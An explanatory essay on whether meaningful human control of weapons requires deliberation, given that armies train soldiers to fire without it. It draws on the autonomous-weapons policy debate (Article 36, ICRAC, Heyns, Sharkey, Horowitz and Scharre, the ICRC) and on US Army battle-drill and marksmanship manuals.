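# Does meaningful human control of weapons require deliberation, if soldiers are trained to respond without it?

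## What is the conflict between human control and combat training?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough control over the use of force to be answerable for it and to keep it lawful. Governments, campaigners and lawyers have disagreed since 2013 about what it demands, mostly in connection with autonomous weapons. On one common reading, a person must deliberate before using force, consciously weighing the reasons for and against it. But armies train soldiers to respond to some threats without deliberating.

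Suppose that gunmen ambush a patrol at close range. One soldier turns towards the muzzle flashes, raises her rifle and fires two or three shots before she has anything she would call a thought about it. The gunmen are enemy fighters and no civilians are near, so her shots are lawful. Most people would probably say the shots were under meaningful human control, since she held the rifle and nobody else chose the target. But if such control requires deliberation, her shots seem not to qualify.

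### Autonomous weapons and their operators

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses almost the same definition. The Israeli Harpy is an old example. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match.

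A UN expert group has spent years trying to define lethal autonomous weapons. Its working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) how the group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and put it back that December. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), called the report "significantly watered down" but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding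 rules.

Discussions of these weapons usually distinguish three arrangements between weapon and operator:

- A person approves each attack before it happens (a human "in the loop").
- A person supervises while the weapon selects and attacks, and can stop it (a human "on the loop").
- No person takes part after activation.

The labels fit official categories only loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches "in the loop" to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. But the Pentagon classes a supervised weapon as autonomous, because it can act without its supervisor's approval. Its semi-autonomous class also includes homing missiles that an operator fires at a particular group of targets, such as a tank formation, without approving each tank separately. The same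 hardware can also fit either label. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can fly a whole mission by itself, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

All of these categories depend on what a person does and when, not on how the person thinks. *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), by the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, sets out a finer scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It runs from the top level, where a human selects the target and starts the attack, to the bottom, where a program does both. The soldier in the ambush did everything herself, so her shots belong at the top. An operator who studies a screen for ten minutes before approving a machine's suggestion comes two levels lower, although he deliberated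 and she did not.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK policy by the British campaign group Article 36. The group is named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

The group was answering an apparent contradiction. In March 2013 a defence minister had promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". Yet a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a human supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the strength of its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal, provided the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that some person always sets some parameters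 of a mission, so a bare promise of human control rules out very little. It asked for control that was meaningful, and for control over "individual attacks". It listed three minimum conditions:

- The operator and the planners have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects of the weapon.
- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
- Those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

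The list does not include deliberation, and the ambushed soldier could arguably meet all three conditions. Later explanations came closer to requiring a particular state of mind in the operator. In a briefing for British politicians, Article 36 (2015) said that control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. A year later, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, which Roff drafted with Richard Moyes of Article 36, ruled out pressing "fire" in response to a computer "without cognitive clarity or awareness". That is close to requiring deliberation, which some definitions do explicitly.

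The phrase "meaningful human control" appealed to people partly because it was loose. Roff and Moyes treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a shared definition. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the phrase, so it was no longer clear whether the control was over a weapon, some of its functions or each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini concluded in 2019 that the requirement was "little more than an empty box". The claim that control requires deliberation is therefore one proposal for what the requirement means, and its supporters have to argue for it.

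### Four things that people call a reflex

The soldier in the ambush might well say that she fired by reflex. Writers on autonomous weapons use the word loosely too. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Heller imagines an exhausted, frightened recruit who meets children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. To hold his fire, the recruit must read the mother's face correctly, see that the children are playing, infer that they are taking no part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. Heller thinks one way he may fail is by "pulling the trigger reflexively", which could mean at least four things.

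An involuntary reflex is an unlearned bodily reaction, such as a blink or a startle. If a bang makes a soldier's hand clench and the rifle fires, the shot is an accident, and hardly anyone would say the soldier controlled it.

A conditioned response is a learned reaction to a cue. Pavlov's dogs, for example, salivated at a signal that had regularly come before food. The cue triggers the reaction whether or not it is useful in that situation.

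A habit is an action that repetition has tied to a setting, such as driving towards the old office on the first day of a new job. Psychologists test for habit by making a reward worthless. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food and still presses it when it no longer wants the food, it is acting from habit.

A skilled action can be just as quick, but it still serves a purpose and adapts to the circumstances. A tennis player returning a fast serve has no time to weigh reasons, but she still adjusts her stroke to the height of the ball and aims away from her opponent.

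Only the startle is entirely untrained. The other three can all be trained responses, meaning actions that practice has made fast and largely automatic when a learned cue appears. A real shot probably mixes several of the four: the soldier flinches by reflex, moves her safety catch from habit and aims with skill. In the ambush, an observer could not easily have told whether habit or skill governed the decisive part, because either would have led her to fire. But if a child had stepped out in front of the gunmen, she might have withheld the shot if she was acting from the right kind of skill, whereas from mere habit she would have fired anyway.

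### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often divide thinking into two types. Type 1 thinking is fast, automatic and intuitive, and relies on rules of thumb. Type 2 thinking is slow, effortful and conscious, and includes deliberation. Heller reports an estimate that people make almost 95% of their decisions by Type 1 thinking, and he thinks the share is probably even higher among soldiers in combat. The estimate comes from a medical journal article on bias, and he offers no measurement for combat. The percentage is also hard to interpret because there is no agreed way to count decisions. His broader point does not depend on an exact number. If control requires Type 2 thinking at the moment of firing, much of ordinary combat happens without control.

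The division between Type 1 and Type 2 thinking simplifies how people act. Habits and skills both count as Type 1, although they differ in the way that matters when a child steps into the line of fire. Many actions also combine the two types, as when a driver talks herself through a difficult junction while her feet work the pedals. Heller says that Type 1 thinking is much less accurate than Type 2. That may be true of untrained guesses about probability, but it may be a poor guide to how well-practised people act in situations like those they practised for.

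### Three duties under the law of war

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its duties often come up in arguments about human control of weapons.

The principle of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

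Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The central one, in Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective. Sari stresses that this duty applies to the particular object being attacked. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still check, as far as feasible, whether the object ahead is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van.

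The duties seem to call for different kinds of thinking. Article 36 argued that nobody can explain where the tipping point in proportionality lies, and that finding it takes a moral judgement, which seems to require deliberation. Heller maintains that much of distinction, such as identifying combatants or recognising surrender, involves little more than recognising objects, and people do that all day without deliberating. In the ambush, the proportionality question was easy because there were no civilians to weigh. If the gunmen had been firing from a crowded school, recognising them quickly and accurately would not have been enough.

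### The puzzle

The conflict between human control and combat training comes down to three claims. Each is plausible alone, and they cannot all be true.

- (A) Force is under meaningful human control only if a person deliberates when it is used.
- (B) A well-trained soldier who lawfully fires a rifle has meaningful human control of that shot.
- (C) Some such soldiers fire without deliberating at the time.

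The contradiction arises for any soldier in (C), such as the one in the ambush. (B) implies that she had meaningful human control of her shot, and (A) implies that she must therefore have deliberated when she fired, but according to (C) she did not. The argument requires (B) to apply to every such soldier. If (B) meant only that trained soldiers usually have control, the one in the ambush could be an exception.

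The case for (A) starts with an operator who presses a button because a computer prompts him to. His control lacks something, and deliberation is a natural candidate. Christof Heyns, a UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, asked for something similar when he wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time the use of force is considered. The case for (B) is that a soldier with a rifle is the ordinary example of a person in control of a weapon. If she lacks control, it is unclear what campaigners fear losing to machines. The case for (C) is that armies teach battle drills, which are standard team actions that begin on a cue, so that soldiers need not stop to deliberate.

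There are four ways out, and each has a price.

Someone who denies (A) thinks control does not require deliberation, perhaps because a skilled response can be sensitive enough to the situation. They must then find another explanation for what is wrong with the operator and his button. They may also have to explain why a machine that responded equally well would still need a human.

Denying (B) means accepting that the soldier's lawful shot was outside meaningful human control. This position is consistent, and a critic of modern armies might welcome it. But then either armies would have to change how they train infantry, or some uses of force would have to be tolerable without meaningful human control. The second option weakens the case for demanding such control of autonomous weapons.

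Denying (C) means claiming that the soldier did deliberate, only very quickly. Experiments can help settle whether this is true, but the answer also depends on what "deliberate" means. If every fast and appropriate response counts as deliberation, (A) remains true but becomes trivial.

The remaining way to resolve the conflict is to let the deliberation happen earlier. This amends (A) by removing the words "when it is used". The soldier need not weigh reasons under fire if she and others weighed them beforehand, when planning the patrol, writing the rules of engagement (the orders on when soldiers may use force) or designing her training. Roff and Moyes allow for this, since they count design, acquisition and training before a war as one layer of human control. The Dutch government has taken a related view, that commanders can exercise meaningful human control at the planning stage.

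The people behind an autonomous weapon also deliberated in advance. Heller argues that when such a weapon kills, whoever determined what kinds of target it would attack has decided to kill. If earlier deliberation is enough for the soldier, defenders of autonomous weapons can ask why it is not enough for the Harpy. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that planning works for targets known beforehand, but much less well for a weapon that loiters over an area looking for one, because the conditions that justified its launch may change while it is in the air. Conditions can also change on a patrol, but the soldier may notice and hold her fire if her training has left her able to.

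## Who says that control requires deliberation, and why?

The demand for deliberation comes largely from a few academics who knew one another's work. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro recounts founding the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009 with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow. Asaro and Sharkey each argued that a person must think before a weapon kills. ICRAC, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, put a version of this demand to governments in 2014, and Christof Heyns drew on Asaro when he defended his own version. These versions differ over who must deliberate, when, and about what.

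### Formulations that ask for deliberation

ICRAC presented three "minimum necessary standards" for meaningful human control in May 2014, when the UN held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, quote them in full. In outline they are:

- A commander or operator has "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning stage.
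- That person's role involves "active cognitive participation", and he or she has "sufficient time for deliberation on the nature of the target". The time must also allow for thought about whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and about its likely side effects.
- Someone has a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

ICRAC asked for time to deliberate rather than deliberation itself, although "active cognitive participation" suggests that the person must use some of that time. That person may be a commander and need not be the one who fires. The soldier in the ambush still fails the standard, because neither she nor her patrol leader had time to think about the gunmen. ICRAC probably did not have her in mind. Two days later, Sauer (2014) spoke for the committee in *ICRAC closing statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting* and called for a ban on autonomous weapons.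 He accepted that the ban might make allowances for some purely defensive automated systems.

Asaro had argued that the authority to start using lethal force must stay with a human, who has a "duty to make a considered and informed decision before taking human lives". Someone must determine that the force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". He thinks the law of war's requirements of distinction, proportionality and military necessity already imply this, as do the human rights to life and due process. "Considered" does not specify how long the decision must take. But Asaro also held that automated processes cannot give a human life the "due consideration" that morality requires, and a soldier who fires before thinking at all may not give it either.

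The best-known wording, "decide afresh", comes from Heyns (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*. He thought killing would become mechanical and inhuman unless a human made a new decision each time.

A year later, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) set out an argument he credits to Asaro. The argument is that people have no authority to use force without applying their minds, and nobody can delegate a power they lack, so nobody can authorise a machine to kill unless a person applies their mind to the killing. But the first premise is about people, so if it holds for every shot, the soldier in the ambush also had no authority to fire, which may be more than the argument's supporters want to conclude.

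Heyns avoided that result by requiring deliberation somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, but "not necessarily as far as every individual release of force is concerned". Someone has to "sign off" on the conclusion that force is necessary in the particular case, as far as that is possible. A squad leader who thinks before ordering an attack on a house could therefore deliberate on behalf of everyone who goes in.

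But Heyns limited how far in advance the deliberation could take place. He objected that people who develop autonomous weapons make the decision to kill in advance, on the basis of hypothetical scenarios. He compared this with a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and no judge may consider the individual case. He saw the same fault in a German law that the Constitutional Court struck down in 2006. The law had let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner.

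Heyns gave an example of advance deliberation that he thought could count as meaningful human control. Suppose an enemy commander is in a building with several civilians. A person identifies the commander as the target and sends in a weapon that will attack only him, within that confined space and soon after launch.

The ambush is a harder case for Heyns, because nobody had considered these particular gunmen before they opened fire. Whoever wrote the rules of engagement had considered ambushes in general, but Heyns distrusted that kind of abstract decision when programmers made it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) quotes his earlier complaint that delegating the decision to machines rules out "a moment of deliberation" in cases where one may be feasible. In an ambush it is not feasible, so the soldier could be excused. But the operators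 of a fast missile-defence system could ask for the same excuse.

Sharkey based his version on psychology. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes automatic from deliberative reasoning, the same division as Type 1 and Type 2 thinking, and uses it to rank five levels of control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
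3. A program picks a target and a person has to approve the attack.
4. A program picks a target and a person has a limited time in which to veto the attack.
5. A program picks a target and attacks it without anyone's involvement.

He regards level 1 as the ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if the person actually deliberates about the targets on the list. That is less likely if the program ranks them, since people tend to take the top one. He rejects the other levels. At level 3, operators come to trust the computer and stop looking for evidence against it. At level 4, they also have to hurry. His example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003.

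The soldier in the ambush does not fit any level of this scale. She did not deliberate, as level 1 requires, and no program offered her a target, as the other levels require. She fits the top level of Amoroso and Tamburrini's version only because that level does not mention deliberation. Sharkey was writing about people who supervise machines, and his ranking may be sound for them without being a general account of control over weapons.

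### Formulations that ask for less

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, started from the weapons armies already use. They argued that states will not adopt a definition that rules out uncontroversial weapons, and that such a definition would also fail to show what is new about autonomy. They thought ICRAC's standards had this fault, because commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock.

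Horowitz and Scharre did not single out the requirement of time to deliberate, but their examples count against it. Troops who enter a room "may have only fractions of a second" to tell a civilian from a combatant, and a fighter pilot may have a few seconds to decide on a missile. The two analysts treat both as being in control. They proposed three components instead:

- Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
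- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have had proper training.

To show what this excludes, they describe a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. Although a human fires it, he lacks meaningful control because he knows nothing about the target or the consequences. More time would not help him, because he has no information to think about. The example supports a requirement of information much better than it supports a requirement of deliberation.

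Horowitz and Scharre say that the people in all their examples decide consciously, including the troops in the room, but they offer no evidence about what happens in those fractions of a second. If the soldier in the ambush fired before she was aware of deciding to, she also fails their standard, which requires a conscious decision. They could reply that someone else made that decision, since they leave open whether control belongs with the senior commander who sets the rules of engagement, the local commander who authorises the mission or the individual who fires.

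Roff and Moyes want whoever presses the button to be aware of what is happening, but they do not include time to deliberate among their conditions. Their four elements of human control are predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the context. Because no human can act within a picosecond, they allow another system to intervene.

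They are stricter about where human judgement is required. A person must apply legal judgement to each attack at the tactical level, the lowest level of command, and a general's orders cannot replace it. A weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. Since a single attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, a patrol leader's judgement might cover many shots. This is close to what Heyns wanted, except that he asked for deliberation and they ask for judgement, which a person can sometimes exercise very quickly.

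### What the reasons for deliberation require

Supporters of these formulations give several reasons for wanting a human to decide, most of which do not require deliberation at the moment force is used.

One reason is respect for the person killed. Heyns thought that killing in war should require both that the law permit it and that a human being find it warranted. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler escorted a damaged American bomber to safety when he could have shot it down. A machine that used all the force the law allows would presumably have fired. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises a related worry that strictly following the law could put autonomous weapons at odds with its humanitarian ethos.

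Mercy of this kind requires someone who can hold back, and people can do so on impulse. Stigler had time to think, but a soldier who lowers her rifle when she sees a frightened face may not have deliberated at all. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, also base their case on dignity, and ask only that humans make life-and-death decisions.

Heyns's comparison with the death penalty implies a stricter requirement, that someone consider the individual case. This means deliberating at some time, and at the moment of force if nobody has done it earlier. But the comparison is weak for combat. A judge considers what the accused has done, whereas Heyns accepts that the law of war lets commanders target people because they belong to a category, such as enemy fighters. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) objects that nobody requires soldiers to consider the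 gravity of what they do every time they pull the trigger. A pacifist might answer that we should require it, but anyone who accepts ordinary soldiering has to accept a less demanding form of respect.

Accuracy is a better reason to deliberate at the moment of force, though only in some settings. Sharkey says that automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, invents causes and intentions, favours existing beliefs and ignores missing evidence. An observer might take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a look around would have shown a wolf among the man's goats. An operator with a screen and ten minutes should check. But Sharkey also says that stress and hurry easily disrupt deliberation, and that automatic processes work well for tennis. Experiments would have to show whether a soldier's snap decision to fire is more like returning a serve or misjudging the goatherd. If practised recognition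 proved more accurate than deliberation under fire, accuracy would be a reason not to deliberate there.

The objection that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants could count against having a human involved at all. Rosert and Sauer point out that if this is the objection, the weapons become acceptable once they can make the distinction. Heyns made a similar concession, writing that a frightened soldier who is unsure about a stranger may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

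Accountability requires a responsible human but not deliberation. Horowitz and Scharre describe the fear of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody is answerable because nobody chose that target. Defense One raises the possibility that governments could close the gap by simply assigning someone the responsibility, but acknowledges that this might be unfair to that person. It would be unfair if the person could not have affected what happened, so accountability requires some real control. Heyns thought that control at the outer edges of the decision-making process could be enough. People are also answerable for acts they did not deliberate about, such as hitting a cyclist while daydreaming at the wheel.

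The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, gives a reason that applies better to the soldier. In a statement on autonomous weapons, the ICRC defined meaningful control in ethical terms as whatever "preserves human agency and responsibility" in decisions to kill and destroy. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) relates this to the link between what a person intends and what the weapon then does. Limits on a weapon's task, type of target, surroundings, operating time and range of movement help to keep that link close. The ICRC thought its ethical concerns, taken together, might rule out autonomous weapons that target people.

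This reason requires an intention, which a person can have without deliberating. The soldier in the ambush meant to hit the gunmen, and her bullets reached them almost at once. A commander could deliberate for a week before launching a weapon that loiters for hours and then destroys something he never meant to attack, and his deliberation would not make that destruction intentional. The user of an autonomous weapon has to form the intention beforehand, and so probably needs some deliberation to choose limits that will keep the weapon from attacking anything else.

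The table compares the formulations on four requirements. All of them require information and some conscious involvement, and they differ mainly on time to deliberate and the power to stop an attack.

| Formulation | Conscious decision | Adequate information | Time to deliberate | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC (2014) | Yes | Yes, full awareness | Yes | Yes |
| Asaro | Yes | Yes | Implied by "considered" | Not stated |
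| Heyns | Yes, at some level | Yes, about the particular case | Yes, where feasible | A real power to override may be enough for control |
| Sharkey | Yes | Yes, full awareness | Yes | Yes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Yes, enough to ensure lawfulness | No | No |
| Roff and Moyes | Awareness, and judgement for each attack | Yes | No | Yes, though another system may do it |

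## How does combat training replace deliberation?

Armies try to achieve the result described in claim (C), that some trained soldiers fire without deliberating at the time. The US Army publishes many of its manuals, so anyone can check which actions it wants soldiers to perform without stopping to think. A manual is good evidence of what an army intends, but weaker evidence of what a soldier thinks under fire.

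### Battle drills

In its 2016 infantry manual, since replaced, the U.S. Army wrote that battle drills were for situations that need a rapid reaction "without the application of a deliberate decision-making process" (quoted in Skovlund, 2024, *How well do you know the Army's 14 battle drills?*). The U.S. Army's *Battle Drills* (2014), a chapter from an earlier handbook for Rangers, has nearly the same definition and describes the drills as "trained responses to enemy actions".

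According to the appendix on battle drills in the 2024 edition of the U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*, soldiers perform the drills "instinctively" on a "predetermined cue (verbal or visual)", with little direction from their leaders. "Instinctively" must refer to a trained response, since nobody is born knowing how to react to an ambush. Nothing in the appendix suggests that the Army wants soldiers to deliberate first.

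The older phrase may rule out less than it seems to, because "a deliberate decision-making process" could simply mean a planning procedure. Platoon and squad leaders normally plan an operation in eight steps, from receiving the mission to supervising the final preparations, with a tentative plan and a reconnaissance in between. A sergeant who skips all eight might still deliberate for two seconds before shouting an order.

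How much deliberation a drill replaces also depends on its cue. The Army's drills for knocking out a bunker and entering a trench will often begin with a spoken order, so someone has decided to attack and the soldiers are carrying out that decision. But if the cue is a muzzle flash, perhaps nobody has made a decision since the patrol set out.

### Reacting to direct fire, step by step

The drill for reacting to direct fire begins when an enemy shoots at a unit on foot or in vehicles. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi (2022) sets it out in 14 steps in a handbook for officer cadets, a local training aid rather than Army-wide doctrine. The wording of most steps makes it easy to tell whether they are automatic or require a decision, although the handbook does not label them that way.

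| Steps | What happens | Automatic or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Those under fire shoot back at known enemy positions and take the nearest cover. | Automatic, though each soldier has to find a target and some cover |
| 3–4 | Team and squad leaders locate enemy positions and direct their soldiers' fire with standard commands. | The form of the command is fixed, but the leader chooses the target and when to stop |
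| 5–8 | Everyone keeps in contact, soldiers point out the enemy, and leaders check on their people. | Routine |
| 9 | The unit leader moves up to the soldiers under fire, bringing a radio operator and, if available, a machine-gun team. | Routine |
| 10–12 | The unit leader works out whether to leave the area, whether the unit can suppress the enemy, how strong the enemy is and where its flanks are. | Judgement |
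| 13 | The unit leader chooses to assault, to go round the enemy or to break contact. | Decided |
| 14 | The unit leader reports to headquarters and starts to move the unit. | Follows from the decision |

Elsewhere, the university's handbook explicitly separates instinctive actions from leaders' decisions. Soldiers in the team that makes contact "instinctively" return fire, find cover, form a line and call out the enemy's distance, direction and description. Their team leader then assesses whether the team can win the fight alone, whether the whole squad must join in, or whether the enemy is too strong for the squad. The squad leader makes a similar assessment one level up. A heading in capitals states that leader decisions drive the drill.

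According to the university, the automatic actions cover the first few seconds so that leaders can save their "complex thought-processes" for exploiting the situation afterwards. On this account, the drill removes deliberation from the initial response so that a leader can think about flanks, for example, instead of having to tell soldiers to shoot back.

Soldiers must also aim their first shots at known enemy positions, so they have to recognise such a position before they shoot, however quickly they do it. The handbook's drill for a squad assault relaxes this condition by having the team in contact place well-aimed fire on "suspected" positions. A soldier who learned both drills could reasonably be unsure how certain she has to be before firing.

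The drill for the soldier in the ambush is more drastic. Soldiers in the killing zone return fire immediately, then either assault straight through the ambush or take cover and throw smoke grenades. The Army has decided beforehand that in both cases they should act without waiting for an order or signal. Skovlund explains that a near ambush is one within hand-grenade range, and that soldiers should respond to one by attacking.

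### Reflexive fire

Battle drills coordinate a team, but they don't specify how one soldier shoots at one person a few metres away. That situation is common in towns. The U.S. Army reports in its 2024 infantry manual that about 90 per cent of targets in towns are within 50 metres of the soldier who identifies them, and that most engagements happen at 35 metres or less.

The U.S. Army's *Rifle Marksmanship M16-/M4-Series Weapons* (2008) has a programme for these distances that begins with "reflexive fire training". The action is a long learned sequence, unlike a reflex such as a blink. The soldier stands 25 metres from the targets with the butt of her rifle in her shoulder and the barrel pointing down. An instructor tells her which way to face and which way to turn. On a cue from the range tower, she turns into a firing stance, moves the selector lever from safe to semi-automatic, aims and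 fires. She then keeps her rifle on the target in case it is still a threat.

A soldier practises the skill first with an empty rifle, then with blanks and finally with live ammunition. The Army believes the skill fades without practice and wants units to repeat the training often.

Most reflexive fire is aimed. The manual describes four aiming techniques for close range. The slowest requires a steady position and properly aligned sights. For targets up to 12 metres away, the Army recommends a faster method in which the soldier looks over the rear sight and places the front sight on the target. "Instinctive fire" is the only technique in which the soldier just points the rifle in the general direction of the enemy. The Army considers it the least accurate and reserves it for emergencies.

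To qualify, the soldier fires ten pairs of shots at distances of 4 to 25 metres, some of them after walking or running. She has three seconds for each pair, from the command "UP". At least 16 of her 20 rounds must hit the designated lethal area, and all 20 must hit the silhouette. The test never requires her to hold her fire, since the right response to "UP" is always to shoot.

### Training soldiers to identify the target

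After training in reflexive fire, every soldier must pass an exercise in target discrimination, which means telling threats from non-threats, before taking that test. The U.S. Army warns in the 2008 manual that shooting too fast at a non-combatant can be as disastrous as shooting too slowly at an enemy.

In the basic version, the soldier faces away from several man-sized silhouettes that carry bowling-pin shapes in different colours. The instructor names a colour and, on command, she turns, finds the matching silhouette and fires two rounds at it. Other versions use squares, triangles and circles, and sometimes the instructor announces a sequence of shapes to shoot in order. She fails if she shoots the wrong target or does not shoot at all.

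Training with coloured targets teaches a limited kind of discrimination, because the instructor has already decided what counts as a threat and the soldier only has to find it. The Army says the targets prepare soldiers to recognise enemy uniforms and make them less likely to hesitate, but recognising uniforms helps only if the enemy wears them.

A harder version of the exercise is closer to what soldiers face among civilians. The soldier learns to look at a person's hands and the centre of the uniform, because a weapon in the hands is the most obvious sign of a threat. She also has to take in the whole figure, since an armed person may be on her own side. The Army saves this version for soldiers who are thoroughly proficient at close-range shooting. Looking at hands still would not have been enough for Heller's recruit, who met children with realistic toy guns.

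Shoot/don't-shoot exercises add cases in which the correct response is to do nothing. The 2008 manual includes a weak version in a note, which advises instructors that mixing in "NO FIRE" commands will add realism and keep soldiers from falling into a pattern. The soldier still holds fire on an instructor's command rather than by her own judgment. Simulators can be more demanding. The Army's Engagement Skills Trainer projects filmed scenes in which a person may reach for a gun or for something harmless, and the soldier must decide which it is.

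The Army replaced the 2008 manual in May 2016, according to the U.S. Army's *MCoE Publishes TC 3-22.9, Rifle and Carbine* (2016). Under the new manual, the U.S. Army's *TC 3-22.9* (2016), a soldier must first detect a possible threat, identify the person as friend, foe or non-combatant, and rank the threats by how dangerous they are. She then begins what the Army calls the shot process, which covers everything from taking up a position to assessing the result. She can interrupt it at any point until the rifle fires.

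The 2016 manual is less clear about whether any of this is conscious. The Army lists "whether, when, and how to engage" among the soldier's conscious actions, but a few pages earlier it says that every soldier must "instinctively know when, how, and where to shoot". It also wants soldiers who face several targets to make split-second decisions and react instinctively. These passages are consistent if "instinctively" means quickly and from practice, and "conscious" means only that the soldier is aware of the action, but they conflict if a conscious decision has to involve weighing reasons. Because the manual was written to teach shooting, it would be unwise to treat its wording as a theory of the mind.

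### How practice makes a response automatic

In these exercises, the soldier sees or hears a cue, responds within a short time, finds out at once whether she succeeded, and repeats the sequence many times. Psychologists call this kind of learning operant conditioning, in which a response to a cue becomes more likely if something rewarding has followed it before. It differs from the conditioning of Pavlov's dogs, which got food whatever they did.

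A range exercise in the 2008 manual called combat field fire has all of these elements. Fifteen targets appear a total of 26 times, at distances of 50 to 300 metres. The first four appear together, and the soldier has 60 seconds to hit them. She fires at each target until it falls and stays down, so she knows immediately whether she has succeeded. Each of her magazines also contains a hidden dummy round. She must change magazines, and clear the rifle when it fails to fire, without prompting.

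Realistic targets matter because people transfer a learned response most easily to situations that resemble the training. A soldier who has fired only at round bull's-eyes has practised holding and aiming a rifle, but nothing on the battlefield looks like the targets she trained on. Man-shaped targets that rise suddenly out of the ground look more like enemy soldiers, but they also look more like civilians, such as a farmer standing up in his field.

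A trained response becomes more automatic when its cue always means the same thing. The psychologists Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin showed this in 1977 with people who searched for letters and digits in rapid displays. Practice made the search fast and almost effortless when the same characters were always the targets, but the search stayed slow and demanded attention when a character could be a target on one trial and a distraction on the next.

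By this reasoning, a range where every figure is a target should train soldiers to shoot at any figure. An exercise in which the colour to shoot keeps changing should produce a slower response that depends on attention. The most useful training would teach soldiers to fire at a cue that nearly always justifies it, such as a rifle being raised to aim at them, so that their response could be both fast and selective. But this extrapolates from characters on a screen to people with guns, and experiments on withholding fire test it more directly.

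### How, when and whether to shoot

When people say that training makes shooting automatic, they may mean the technique, the timing of the shot, or the willingness to shoot at a person. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal.

There is good evidence that training replaces deliberation in weapon handling. In the 2008 manual, the Army tells soldiers to practise firing two rapid rounds "until it becomes instinctive", gives them eight seconds to change a magazine, and drills them to drop to one knee and clear a jammed rifle without thinking. The U.S. Army Reserve describes a skilled shooter as carrying out the shot process as a "subconsciously-programmed response" while attending to her surroundings. This kind of automaticity doesn't threaten human control, because a soldier who no longer thinks about her safety catch can give more attention to the person in front of her.

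Armies also try to automate the timing of the shot. The battle drills attach returning fire to a cue, and the qualification test rewards a fast response to a command. But neither shows that the timing is automatic in combat. The manual sets a three-second standard but doesn't give data on how soldiers perform. In those three seconds a soldier has to turn, aim and fire twice, but may still have time for a very quick thought. The test also uses an unmistakable command from a range tower, while a soldier on patrol may have to decide whether a bang was a shot. The manuals make it likely that some soldiers fire before they deliberate, but they don't show how many do so or how often.

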